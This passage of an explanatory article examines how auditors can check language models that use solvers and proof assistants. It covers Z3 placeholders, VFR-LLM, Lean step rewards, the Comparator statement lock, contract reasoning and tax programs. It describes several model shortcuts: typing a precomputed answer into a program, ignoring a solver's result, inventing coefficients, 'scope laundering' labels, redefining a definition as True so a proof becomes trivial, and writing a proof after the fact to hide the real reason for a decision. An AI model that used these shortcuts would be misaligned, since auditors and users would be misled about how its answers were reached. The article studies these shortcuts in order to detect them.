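    s.add(1 <= chair[p], chair[p] <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(*chair.values()))
s.add(chair[VALUES["P1"]] < chair[VALUES["P2"]])
s.add(chair[VALUES["P3"]] < chair[VALUES["P4"]])

print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

For the original puzzle, the system supplies these values:

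```python
VALUES = {"P1": "Ann", "P2": "Cy", "P3": "Cy", "P4": "Bob"}
```

Z3 then returns Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3. If P1 is Bob, P2 and P3 are both Ann, and P4 is Cy, the same program returns Bob 1, Ann 2, Cy 3. Any of the six seatings could be the answer, depending on the values, so a model that hardcoded a seating would be guessing. Anyone who suspects hardcoding can also rerun the program with new values.

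Optimization researchers already work this way. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) distinguishes abstract models, whose parameters are symbols, from concrete models, which have the numbers filled in. *NLData2Opt* (2026) uses AMPL, a modelling language that separates a model's structure from its data so that one model can run on many datasets.

### Where placeholders don't help

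Amonkar and colleagues used placeholders with two models, and only on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning, because the values in those problems separate cleanly from the structure. Many logic puzzles are more like the chairs example with one placeholder per person. Their clues are relations, so renaming the people and pets would not make the solution any harder to work out.

Placeholders also don't prevent or expose encoding errors. If the model reverses a clue, the program still prints a wrong answer, and the model has no answer of its own to compare with it.

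The protection also ends once the model sees the values. An agent that can run code several times could print `VALUES`, solve the puzzle in prose and type the seating into its next program.

In *MiniOpt*, Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026) moved the tables of an optimization benchmark into separate data files. Both general and specialised models got noticeably worse, although a small model they had trained to focus on a problem's structure declined much less. The models often wrote correct code to load the files and then used invented coefficients in the formulas. Moving the data didn't stop them from typing in numbers, but it made those numbers likely to be wrong, which an ordinary accuracy test can detect.

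Another limit appears in school word problems, where most of the reasoning is deciding what to add or multiply. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers in these problems with symbols, had a model write the derivation in those symbols, and left the calculation to an equation solver. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced derivations that didn't fit the problem, so they added reinforcement learning. The model still decides what to add or multiply, and the solver does only the arithmetic.

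### Recording where each part of an answer came from

A pipeline can record what each component contributed instead of hiding anything from the model. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (Ramírez and Alvarez, 2026) describes one such pipeline, VFR-LLM (short for "verifiable formalization and repair"), which handles ordering puzzles and runs on a laptop.

A small language model makes one call, in which it lists the constraints and quotes the sentence behind each one. Ordinary code checks the quotations, repairs certain errors and applies fixed rules. A solver then tries every possible order. Suppose the second chairs clue says that Bob sits right of Cy. In simplified form, the record would contain:

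```text
translation   before(ann, cy)        "Ann sits left of Cy"
translation   after(bob, cy)         "Bob sits right of Cy"
fixed rule    before(cy, bob)        from after(bob, cy)
search        ann 1, cy 2, bob 3     satisfies both constraints
```

If the model had worked out in advance that Ann belongs in chair 1 and added that as a constraint, it would have no sentence to quote for it. The check should flag that constraint, but might miss it if the model quoted a real but irrelevant sentence. The model also can't replace the solver's result with its own, because code builds the final answer from the solver's result.

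Ramírez and Alvarez tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 120 puzzles with three, five or seven items. It scored 31.7% when it answered directly and 28.3% with a majority vote over five attempts. A basic pipeline that sent the model's translation to the solver without the checks and repairs scored 27.5%, while VFR-LLM scored 93.3%.

The basic pipeline used the same prompt and kind of model call, so the checks and repairs must account for nearly all the improvement. Rejecting faulty translations without repairing them gave only 25%. The repair code therefore did much of what a reader might credit to the model. It rewrites badly formed comparisons, removes unsupported rules, and swaps the two items in a constraint if the quoted sentence shows that the model reversed them. Ramírez and Alvarez acknowledge that repair could become a hidden form of reasoning, so they log each attempt.

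The puzzles also suited the method. The test set included only puzzles that fixed rules could convert into the system's notation, and the solver got all 120 right when the constraints came from those rules instead of a language model. On the same puzzles, another small model, Gemma-3n, scored 37.5% with VFR-LLM and 35% without it.

The paper reports that Qwen's answers were right in 99.1% of cases with a fully traceable translation and in none of the others. This is weaker evidence about quoting sources than it seems, because a translation counted as fully traceable only if it completely matched the benchmark's own constraints, and a solver that receives the right constraints will normally return the right order. A user with a new puzzle has no list of correct constraints to check the translation against.

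VFR-LLM took 11.3 seconds per puzzle, compared with 3.6 for a direct answer and 16.5 for the vote. Writing the translation took nearly all of the 11.3 seconds, and the search took about three milliseconds.

### A shared interface to Prolog

Many pipelines connect a model to a solver with code written for one task. PrologMCP, the Prolog server described at the start, instead uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents find and call tools. A program stays loaded between calls, and the server offers nine tools for loading, querying, inspecting and repairing it. One tool, for example, suggests similar names when a query uses a predicate that doesn't exist.

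Another tool returns a proof tree, which lists the facts and rules that Prolog used to prove a goal. For the query `before(ann, bob)`, the tree should contain the clues that Ann is left of Cy and Cy is left of Bob. If the model had entered `before(ann, bob)` as a fact, the tree would show only that fact. A further tool rebuilds the source of the loaded program, so a reader can inspect what Prolog ran.

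Mensfelt and colleagues found that Prolog helped GPT-4.1 much more than Claude on the 400 deduction questions mentioned earlier. GPT-4.1 scored 76.2% when it had to answer in one word and 100% with Prolog. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.8% without Prolog but took 11.3 seconds per question, compared with 4.2 seconds for GPT-4.1 with Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly slower with Prolog than with extended reasoning and used about 50% more tokens.

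The harder subset contained 200 questions on which the dataset's unusual treatment of "not" conflicts with Prolog's. GPT-4.1 with Prolog scored 99%, and o4-mini scored 94%. Every prompt included the dataset's rule for "not", but the Prolog prompt also specified how to encode it, so the researchers had done part of the translation in advance.

These results come from a single machine-made benchmark. Every program ran on the first attempt, so the experiment hardly used the repair tools or the proof trees. A proof tree also can't show whether the agent used Prolog's result in its reply.

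### Rewarding single steps of a Lean proof

Another way to intervene is through training. Plain GRPO penalizes a good step in a failed proof as much as the step that broke it. The structure rewards for Prolog were meant to add detail by counting parts of a program. Lean reports where a proof first goes wrong, so its output can be used to score the steps themselves.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use this report as a reward. Lean proofs often consist of tactics, which are commands that each transform or close a goal. The reward for each tactic is

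$$r_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails later on} \\ -0.1 & \text{at the first error and after it} \end{cases}$$

They subtract the group's success rate from this number and add the result to the ordinary advantage, but only for the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic, so it reflects the choice of what to do next.

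Suppose one of four attempts at a theorem succeeds. The success rate is 0.25, and the sample standard deviation is 0.5.

| Where the tactic stands | Ordinary advantage | Step-level part | Total on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.50 | +0.75 | +2.25 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.85 |

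The reward still discourages valid steps in failed proofs almost as much as invalid ones. Much of the extra signal comes from the added weight on the first token of each tactic.

The measured gains were small. On miniF2F, STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, solved 56.7% of the test problems within 64 attempts before this training, 57.9% after training on whole-proof rewards alone, and 59.2% with step-level rewards added. On ProofNet, all three versions solved about 19%. When Kim and Yun gave every step in a failed proof the same penalty, the prover solved 58.7% of miniF2F, so locating the error accounted for only part of the gain. The extra computation was negligible because Lean was already checking every proof.

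This reward doesn't measure whether a valid step is useful. In one failed proof about an unknown function on the integers, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't handle such a function. The substitutions were pointless, but Lean accepted them, so they received only the milder penalty. In a successful proof, a redundant step receives the same reward as the decisive one.

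The reward also doesn't address translation or solving in prose, because each model received a finished theorem statement and wrote only Lean code, with no long reasoning trace. If a statement already assumed its conclusion, a one-line proof would earn the full reward. Kim and Yun leave open how to reward individual steps when a model reasons at length before it writes a proof.

### Which shortcuts each design removes

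A solver call can contribute nothing to the answer, either because the program already contains the answer or because the model ignores the solver's result. The table also includes a third failure, translating the problem incorrectly into formal language, because a design that prevents the first two can easily seem to prevent this one.

| Design | Answer typed into the program | Model disregards the result | Formal version is wrong |
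|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Much rarer for GPT-OSS on Meeting Planning | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Batching | No figures | Not addressed | More wrong answers on logic grids |
| Placeholders | Ruled out while the hidden values determine the answer | Ruled out only if the program's output is the answer | Not addressed |
| VFR-LLM | Flagged if no quoted sentence supports it | Ruled out, because code builds the answer | Repairs some errors |
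| PrologMCP | Possible, but visible in the source and proof tree | Possible | Reports faulty code but not wrong meaning |
| Step-level Lean rewards | Not addressed | Can't arise, because the proof is the answer | Not addressed |

Locking a formal statement before the proof begins belongs with these designs too, but only if software enforces the lock.

Placeholders are the only design in the table that prevents the model from typing in an answer, with evidence that this doesn't reduce accuracy. When the program's output is the final answer, as in the experiment, they also prevent the model from overruling the solver. This can reduce accuracy when the translation is poor, because the model can't substitute a better answer of its own. Ramírez and Alvarez saw this with Phi-4-mini-reasoning on 120 ordering puzzles that included rules about groups of items. The model scored 18.3% when it answered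 directly and 4.2% when VFR-LLM made it depend on its own formalizations.

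## What a formal check lets an auditor conclude

An auditor who receives an answer with a proof or a solver log may want to establish any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A fixed formal statement is true | A proof that a trusted checker accepts |
| The user's question got the right answer | A sound proof or verdict, a faithful translation of the question and an accurate report of the result |
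| The record shows how the model decided | Evidence that the answer depended on the formal step |

A checked proof is enough on its own only for the claim in the top row.

### When a proof settles the matter

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely autonomously, and it runs to 13 million lines of Lean. An auditor doesn't have to read them, because the kernel checks every step and the statement itself is short. It could look like this:

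```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry     -- the proof goes here
```

Anyone who knows the theorem can compare this with Fermat's claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The kernel applies the same rules whether Claude followed a published argument or stumbled on the right steps after thousands of failures.

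Other statements take more work to read. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which polynomials are easy to compute. Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper by Claude and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's Lean proof has about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

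The conjecture compares two quantities that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. An arithmetic circuit computes such expressions from additions, multiplications and constants. For an $n \times n$ matrix, the determinant has a circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of $n$. The labs proved that the permanent has none. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's result is that a circuit for the permanent needs a size of at least

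$$e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)} = n^{\,\Omega\left((\log n)^{1/3}\right)}$$

where $\Omega$ stands for "at least some constant times". The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so the size eventually exceeds $n^2$, $n^{100}$ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but leads to the same conclusion.

To know what the Lean theorem establishes, a reader has to check how the files define a circuit, its size and the permanent. If the definition of a circuit left out constants, the theorem would be weaker but could keep the same name. The reader also has to check the number system, because in systems where 1 + 1 = 0, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the lower bound for the permanent fails. Separating VP from VNP in such systems requires a different polynomial. The Lean Language Reference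 distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

An auditor can also know that a statement is true without understanding why. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimization problems are hard to find. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had understood the proof yet, although it had a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The certificate was already enough for anyone who only needed to know whether the conjecture was true.

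### The scope of one proved property

Formal statements about software often cover much less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass an input to some of its functions. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved them in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

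The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. For a compiled test program $B$, the property is roughly

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB, } B \text{ exits normally on } x$$

A normal exit here means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Ordinary fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, so proving the property for all of them is a large improvement.

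But a function that returned the wrong result without crashing would still satisfy the property. The proof also doesn't cover larger inputs or functions that the test program never calls. The proof applies to code compiled for RISC-V processors and relies on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. On a laptop with a different kind of processor, the same library runs as different compiled code.

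According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard for its data format. This specification is stronger than the no-crash one, which code could meet by always returning an empty result.

The length of a proof doesn't indicate how much it covers. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Smith (2026) puts that total in the headline, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that the libraries have no bugs. To judge the coverage, an auditor would need the list of test programs and the property proved for each.

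### Holding the statement fixed

When the person who wants the proof and the model that writes it work in the same files, the auditor also has to know that the statement didn't change. Comparator, the Lean tool mentioned earlier, enforces a lock on the statement. According to the *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the tool takes two files. The trusted file, Challenge, contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and Solution contains the same theorem with a proof from someone the user doesn't have to trust.

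Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what untrusted code can do to the computer, and exports the results. It then checks that the theorem is the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms (normally Lean's three standard ones) and that the kernel accepts the proof.

Comparing the text of the two theorems wouldn't be enough. Suppose the trusted file for the chairs puzzle defines its own term for "left of":

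```lean
def LeftOf (a b : Nat) : Prop := a < b

theorem ann_left_of_bob (ann cy bob : Nat)
    (h1 : LeftOf ann cy) (h2 : LeftOf cy bob) : LeftOf ann bob := sorry
```

A submission could repeat the theorem word for word but define `LeftOf a b` as `True`, and the proof would then be trivial. Comparator rejects this because it also compares every definition that the statement uses.

Some challenges deliberately leave a definition open. In an example on Reservoir, the challenge is to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a proposition and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The equivalence would then hold trivially, and Comparator would accept it. The documentation therefore requires another verifier, who may be a human, for open definitions.

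Even when the formal statement is complete, an auditor must still trust several things. The Lean Language Reference lists the soundness of Lean's logic, the correctness of Comparator, the security of the sandbox and the absence of a bug that affects every checker. A second, independently written checker, nanoda, reduces the risk of such a bug. The last item is human error in the trusted file, which no additional checker can fix. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page describes another tool that compares submitted Lean code with a fixed specification, and it has the same limit.

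*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs with an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and returns a proof only after Comparator accepts it. The service proved 1,896 of 2,012 benchmark entries. Its instructions wrongly told the model that every statement was provable. One program-verification task lacked a condition that its theorem needed, and nine other verification conditions were also false. Comparator didn't let the model add what was missing, and in separate runs EUREKA proved that these ten statements were false.

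Some of EUREKA's accepted proofs are conditional, and a success rate doesn't show this. In StochBench, a benchmark of 450 graduate-level statements about random processes, 336 assume properties of objects that Lean's mathematical library doesn't define yet. EUREKA proved 243 of them. Each of those proofs shows that the conclusion holds if the objects have the assumed properties, and an auditor has to decide whether they do. A later search found that two of the unproved statements in this group were false.

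### How errors add up between question and answer

Getting from a true statement to a right answer involves the whole pipeline. Suppose none of the following happens on a question: the model mistranslates it, the solver returns a wrong verdict, or the reply misreports the verdict. Then the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one of these errors, which gives an upper limit on how often wrong answers occur:

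$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le P(\text{mistranslated}) + P(\text{wrong verdict}) + P(\text{misreported})$$

If a pipeline mistranslates 5% of questions, gets a wrong verdict on 0.1% and misreports the verdict on 2%, at most 7.1% of its answers are wrong, which is the sum of the three rates. This limit holds even if the errors are not independent.

The true number can be lower. If all 20 misreported questions were also among the 50 mistranslated ones, at most 51 answers could be wrong. A bad translation can also lead to the right answer, as when the chairs program omitted a clue but still returned the right seating.

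Making the solver perfect would lower the limit by only 0.1 points, while halving the translation errors would lower it by 2.5. A certificate covers the solver's verdict but not the model's sentence about it. Ordinary code can compute the answer from the verdict instead, and if that code has no bugs, the last 2% disappears and the limit drops to 5.1%.

An auditor should also check which questions the percentages cover. If the pipeline declines to answer half of the 1,000 questions, all 71 errors could be among the 500 answers it gives, which would make 14.2% of them wrong. More generally, if the rates are calculated over all questions but the pipeline answers only a share $q$ of them, the limit on the error rate among answers the user sees is the original limit divided by $q$.

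The translation rate is the hardest to establish, even with the statement checks described earlier. It also depends heavily on the subject, so a rate measured on school mathematics is weak evidence of the rate for contracts.

### Contracts and unstated assumptions

*Know Your Limits* (2026), a study from the machine learning conference ICML, asked whether language models reason faithfully about contracts. Each problem pairs a passage from a contract with a hypothesis about it. The hypothesis follows from the passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The study compared three methods across Claude, DeepSeek, GPT, Llama and Qwen models:

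- In plain classification, the model reads the text and picks a label.
- In LLM-based formal reasoning, the model works from a formal version of the text but does the deduction itself.
- In solver-based formal reasoning, the model writes a Z3 program, and Z3 does the deduction.

The model's own formal reasoning had the highest accuracy, but it often gave "entailment" or "contradiction" when the solver returned "neutral". The study calls this "scope laundering", because the label appears to come from a formal derivation that doesn't support it. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

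These rates show that the formal text didn't justify the label, but not that the label was wrong. A model may have chosen a sensible label from the contract's ordinary meaning while its formal version left out something the conclusion needs. Many of the Z3 programs also failed. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's outputs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, though none of Claude's were. Whether or not the label is right, the formal text is unreliable evidence for an auditor. The model also supplied the verdict here, so the log lacks even the real solver verdict that a decorative call would leave.

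Missing assumptions are a more basic problem than faulty code. When annotators relabelled the contracts, they counted a hypothesis as entailed only if the passage guaranteed it without outside knowledge. Many conclusions that lawyers would accept did not meet this standard. For example, lawyers normally read a contractual duty as excluding illegal acts, but a solver applies that assumption only if someone adds it.

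Suppose a contract forbids a company from disclosing information to third parties, and the question is whether it may show the information to its accountant. A solver can test this by separately adding "the company may show it to the accountant" and its negation to the contract. If both versions are satisfiable, the contract doesn't settle the question. Adding the assumption that an accountant is a third party makes the first version unsatisfiable, so the answer becomes "no". A lawyer might reject the assumption, since some confidentiality agreements treat professional advisers as part of the company's side.

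When the formal version adds assumptions $A$ to the contract $C$, the solver shows that the conclusion $H$ follows from $C$ and $A$ together. An auditor who reports that "the contract forbids it" leaves out $A$. In one of the study's examples, about keeping confidential information after returning or destroying it, the formal version included duties and permissions that weren't in the passage. Z3 would treat those additions like any other premise.

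*Know Your Limits* proposes that the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and that a lawyer then decide whether to accept them. The lawyer would review one or two specific points instead of the whole document. The proposal needs to restrict what counts as an assumption, because the smallest assumption that makes a conclusion follow can be the conclusion itself.

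### What agreement between a model and its program is worth

Auditors often have no known answer to check against, so they may be reassured when the model's own answer matches its program's output. How much the match should reassure them depends on how the model wrote the program.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions of some kind. Its program agrees with 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. After seeing them agree, the auditor can update the 90% with Bayes' rule:

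$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.855}{0.865} \approx 98.8\%$$

In Amonkar and colleagues' study, independent programs repeated a wrong answer from the trace 44% of the time. If the program agrees with wrong answers at that rate, the 0.10 in the formula becomes 0.44 and the result falls to 95.1%. If the program copies the model's answer, it agrees with every answer, right or wrong, and the auditor learns nothing from the agreement.

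| How the program came about | Agrees with right answers | Agrees with wrong answers | Chance of being right after agreement | Chance of being right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its own search, with few shared errors | 95% | 10% | 98.8% | 33.3% |
| Does its own search, but often shares the model's errors | 95% | 44% | 95.1% | 44.6% |
| Copies the model's answer | 100% | 100% | 90% | They never disagree |

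An auditor who assumes the top row when the bottom row is true will expect about 1.2% of the agreed answers to be wrong, when the real figure is 10%. The program's output looks the same in both cases, so to choose the right row the auditor needs evidence about whether the program computed its answer, for example from running it on changed inputs.

### Tax calculations with a record

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) reports figures on agreement from 100 test cases. In each case, models had to work out how much tax someone owed under nine lightly edited sections of US law. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

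In the direct method, the model read the law and the case and calculated the tax in prose. In the most successful Prolog method, the model received the law and five similar cases, all translated into Prolog by humans. It wrote only the facts of the new case, and Prolog calculated the tax. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

The researchers also tried accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed. The attempts were separate, so a program couldn't copy the number from the direct answer.

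| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one program | 87 | 8 | 5 | 91.6% |
| GPT-4.1, two programs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1, program and direct answer agree | 47 | 0 | 53 | 100% |
| GPT-5, one program | 86 | 9 | 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5, two programs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | 93.3% |
| GPT-5, program and direct answer agree | 71 | 5 | 24 | 93.4% |

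GPT-4.1's direct answers were right only 48% of the time, but every answer that the two methods agreed on was right. Two different mistakes in a tax calculation rarely produce the same dollar amount, so agreement is evidence that the answer is right. It would be weaker evidence on the contract problems, where there are only three labels and two wrong answers can easily coincide. With 47 cases, the true error rate for answers the methods agree on could still be around 6%.

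Two programs from GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in five cases, probably because the model misread the case the same way both times. For GPT-5, replacing one of the programs with a direct answer hardly helped, since it removed one more error but lost 13 right answers.

Caution also cost money. Jurayj and colleagues counted $270, the average cost of filing taxes in the US, for every case that the system left to a human, and added the costs of wrong amounts. By this measure, requiring GPT-4.1's program and direct answer to agree cost $143.10 per case, compared with $40.08 for requiring two programs to agree. The cheapest system, at $15.78, was a single program from GPT-5. The paper's discussion gives that figure for a system in which two attempts must agree, but its table lists $29.28 for that version.

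Jurayj and colleagues also favour Prolog because taxpayers and auditors can inspect the calculation afterwards and are guaranteed that the result followed the program's steps. An auditor can correct a wrong figure and rerun the calculation, as with the earlier Prolog program for Walter's pay, but can't do this with a prose explanation.

The guarantee covers what follows from the program, but not how the model got the facts from the text. It is most useful when humans have translated the law into rules, since the model then has little room to insert a tax amount it worked out itself. In another version, the models wrote the rules as well as the facts, and OpenAI's o3 got 75 cases right and 15 wrong. The output still followed from the program, but an auditor would have to read the rules to find out whether they expressed the law or produced an amount the model had already chosen.

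### Proofs written after the decision

A formal record can be valuable even if the model wrote it only after deciding. If the question is whether a theorem is true or a tax amount is right, the order doesn't matter. Writing the record can also expose mistakes. OpenNET reports that Claude's work on the open-source libraries uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat.

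Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a similar case in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean. This led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs because formalizing code forces people and models to state their assumptions. But they argue that it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. They add that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove.

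The main argument against such records is that people may trust them too much. *Know Your Limits* warns that users may think symbolic output is infallible because it looks formal, though it is only as reliable as the translation. The concern is reasonable, but the study didn't measure how users respond. The risk is probably greatest when the record is too long to read and has no plain description of what it covers.

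Whether the proof came before or after the decision matters more when an auditor wants to know why a model made a decision about a person. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant and supplies a checked proof that her income is below the limit in the lender's rules. The proof shows that the rules justify the rejection, but not that the model rejected her because of her income. It may have rejected her because of her postcode and generated the proof afterwards. If so, it may approve people from other areas whose incomes are also below the limit. To find out, the auditor can submit the same application with a different postcode. If the model approves it, her income was not the reason for the rejection.
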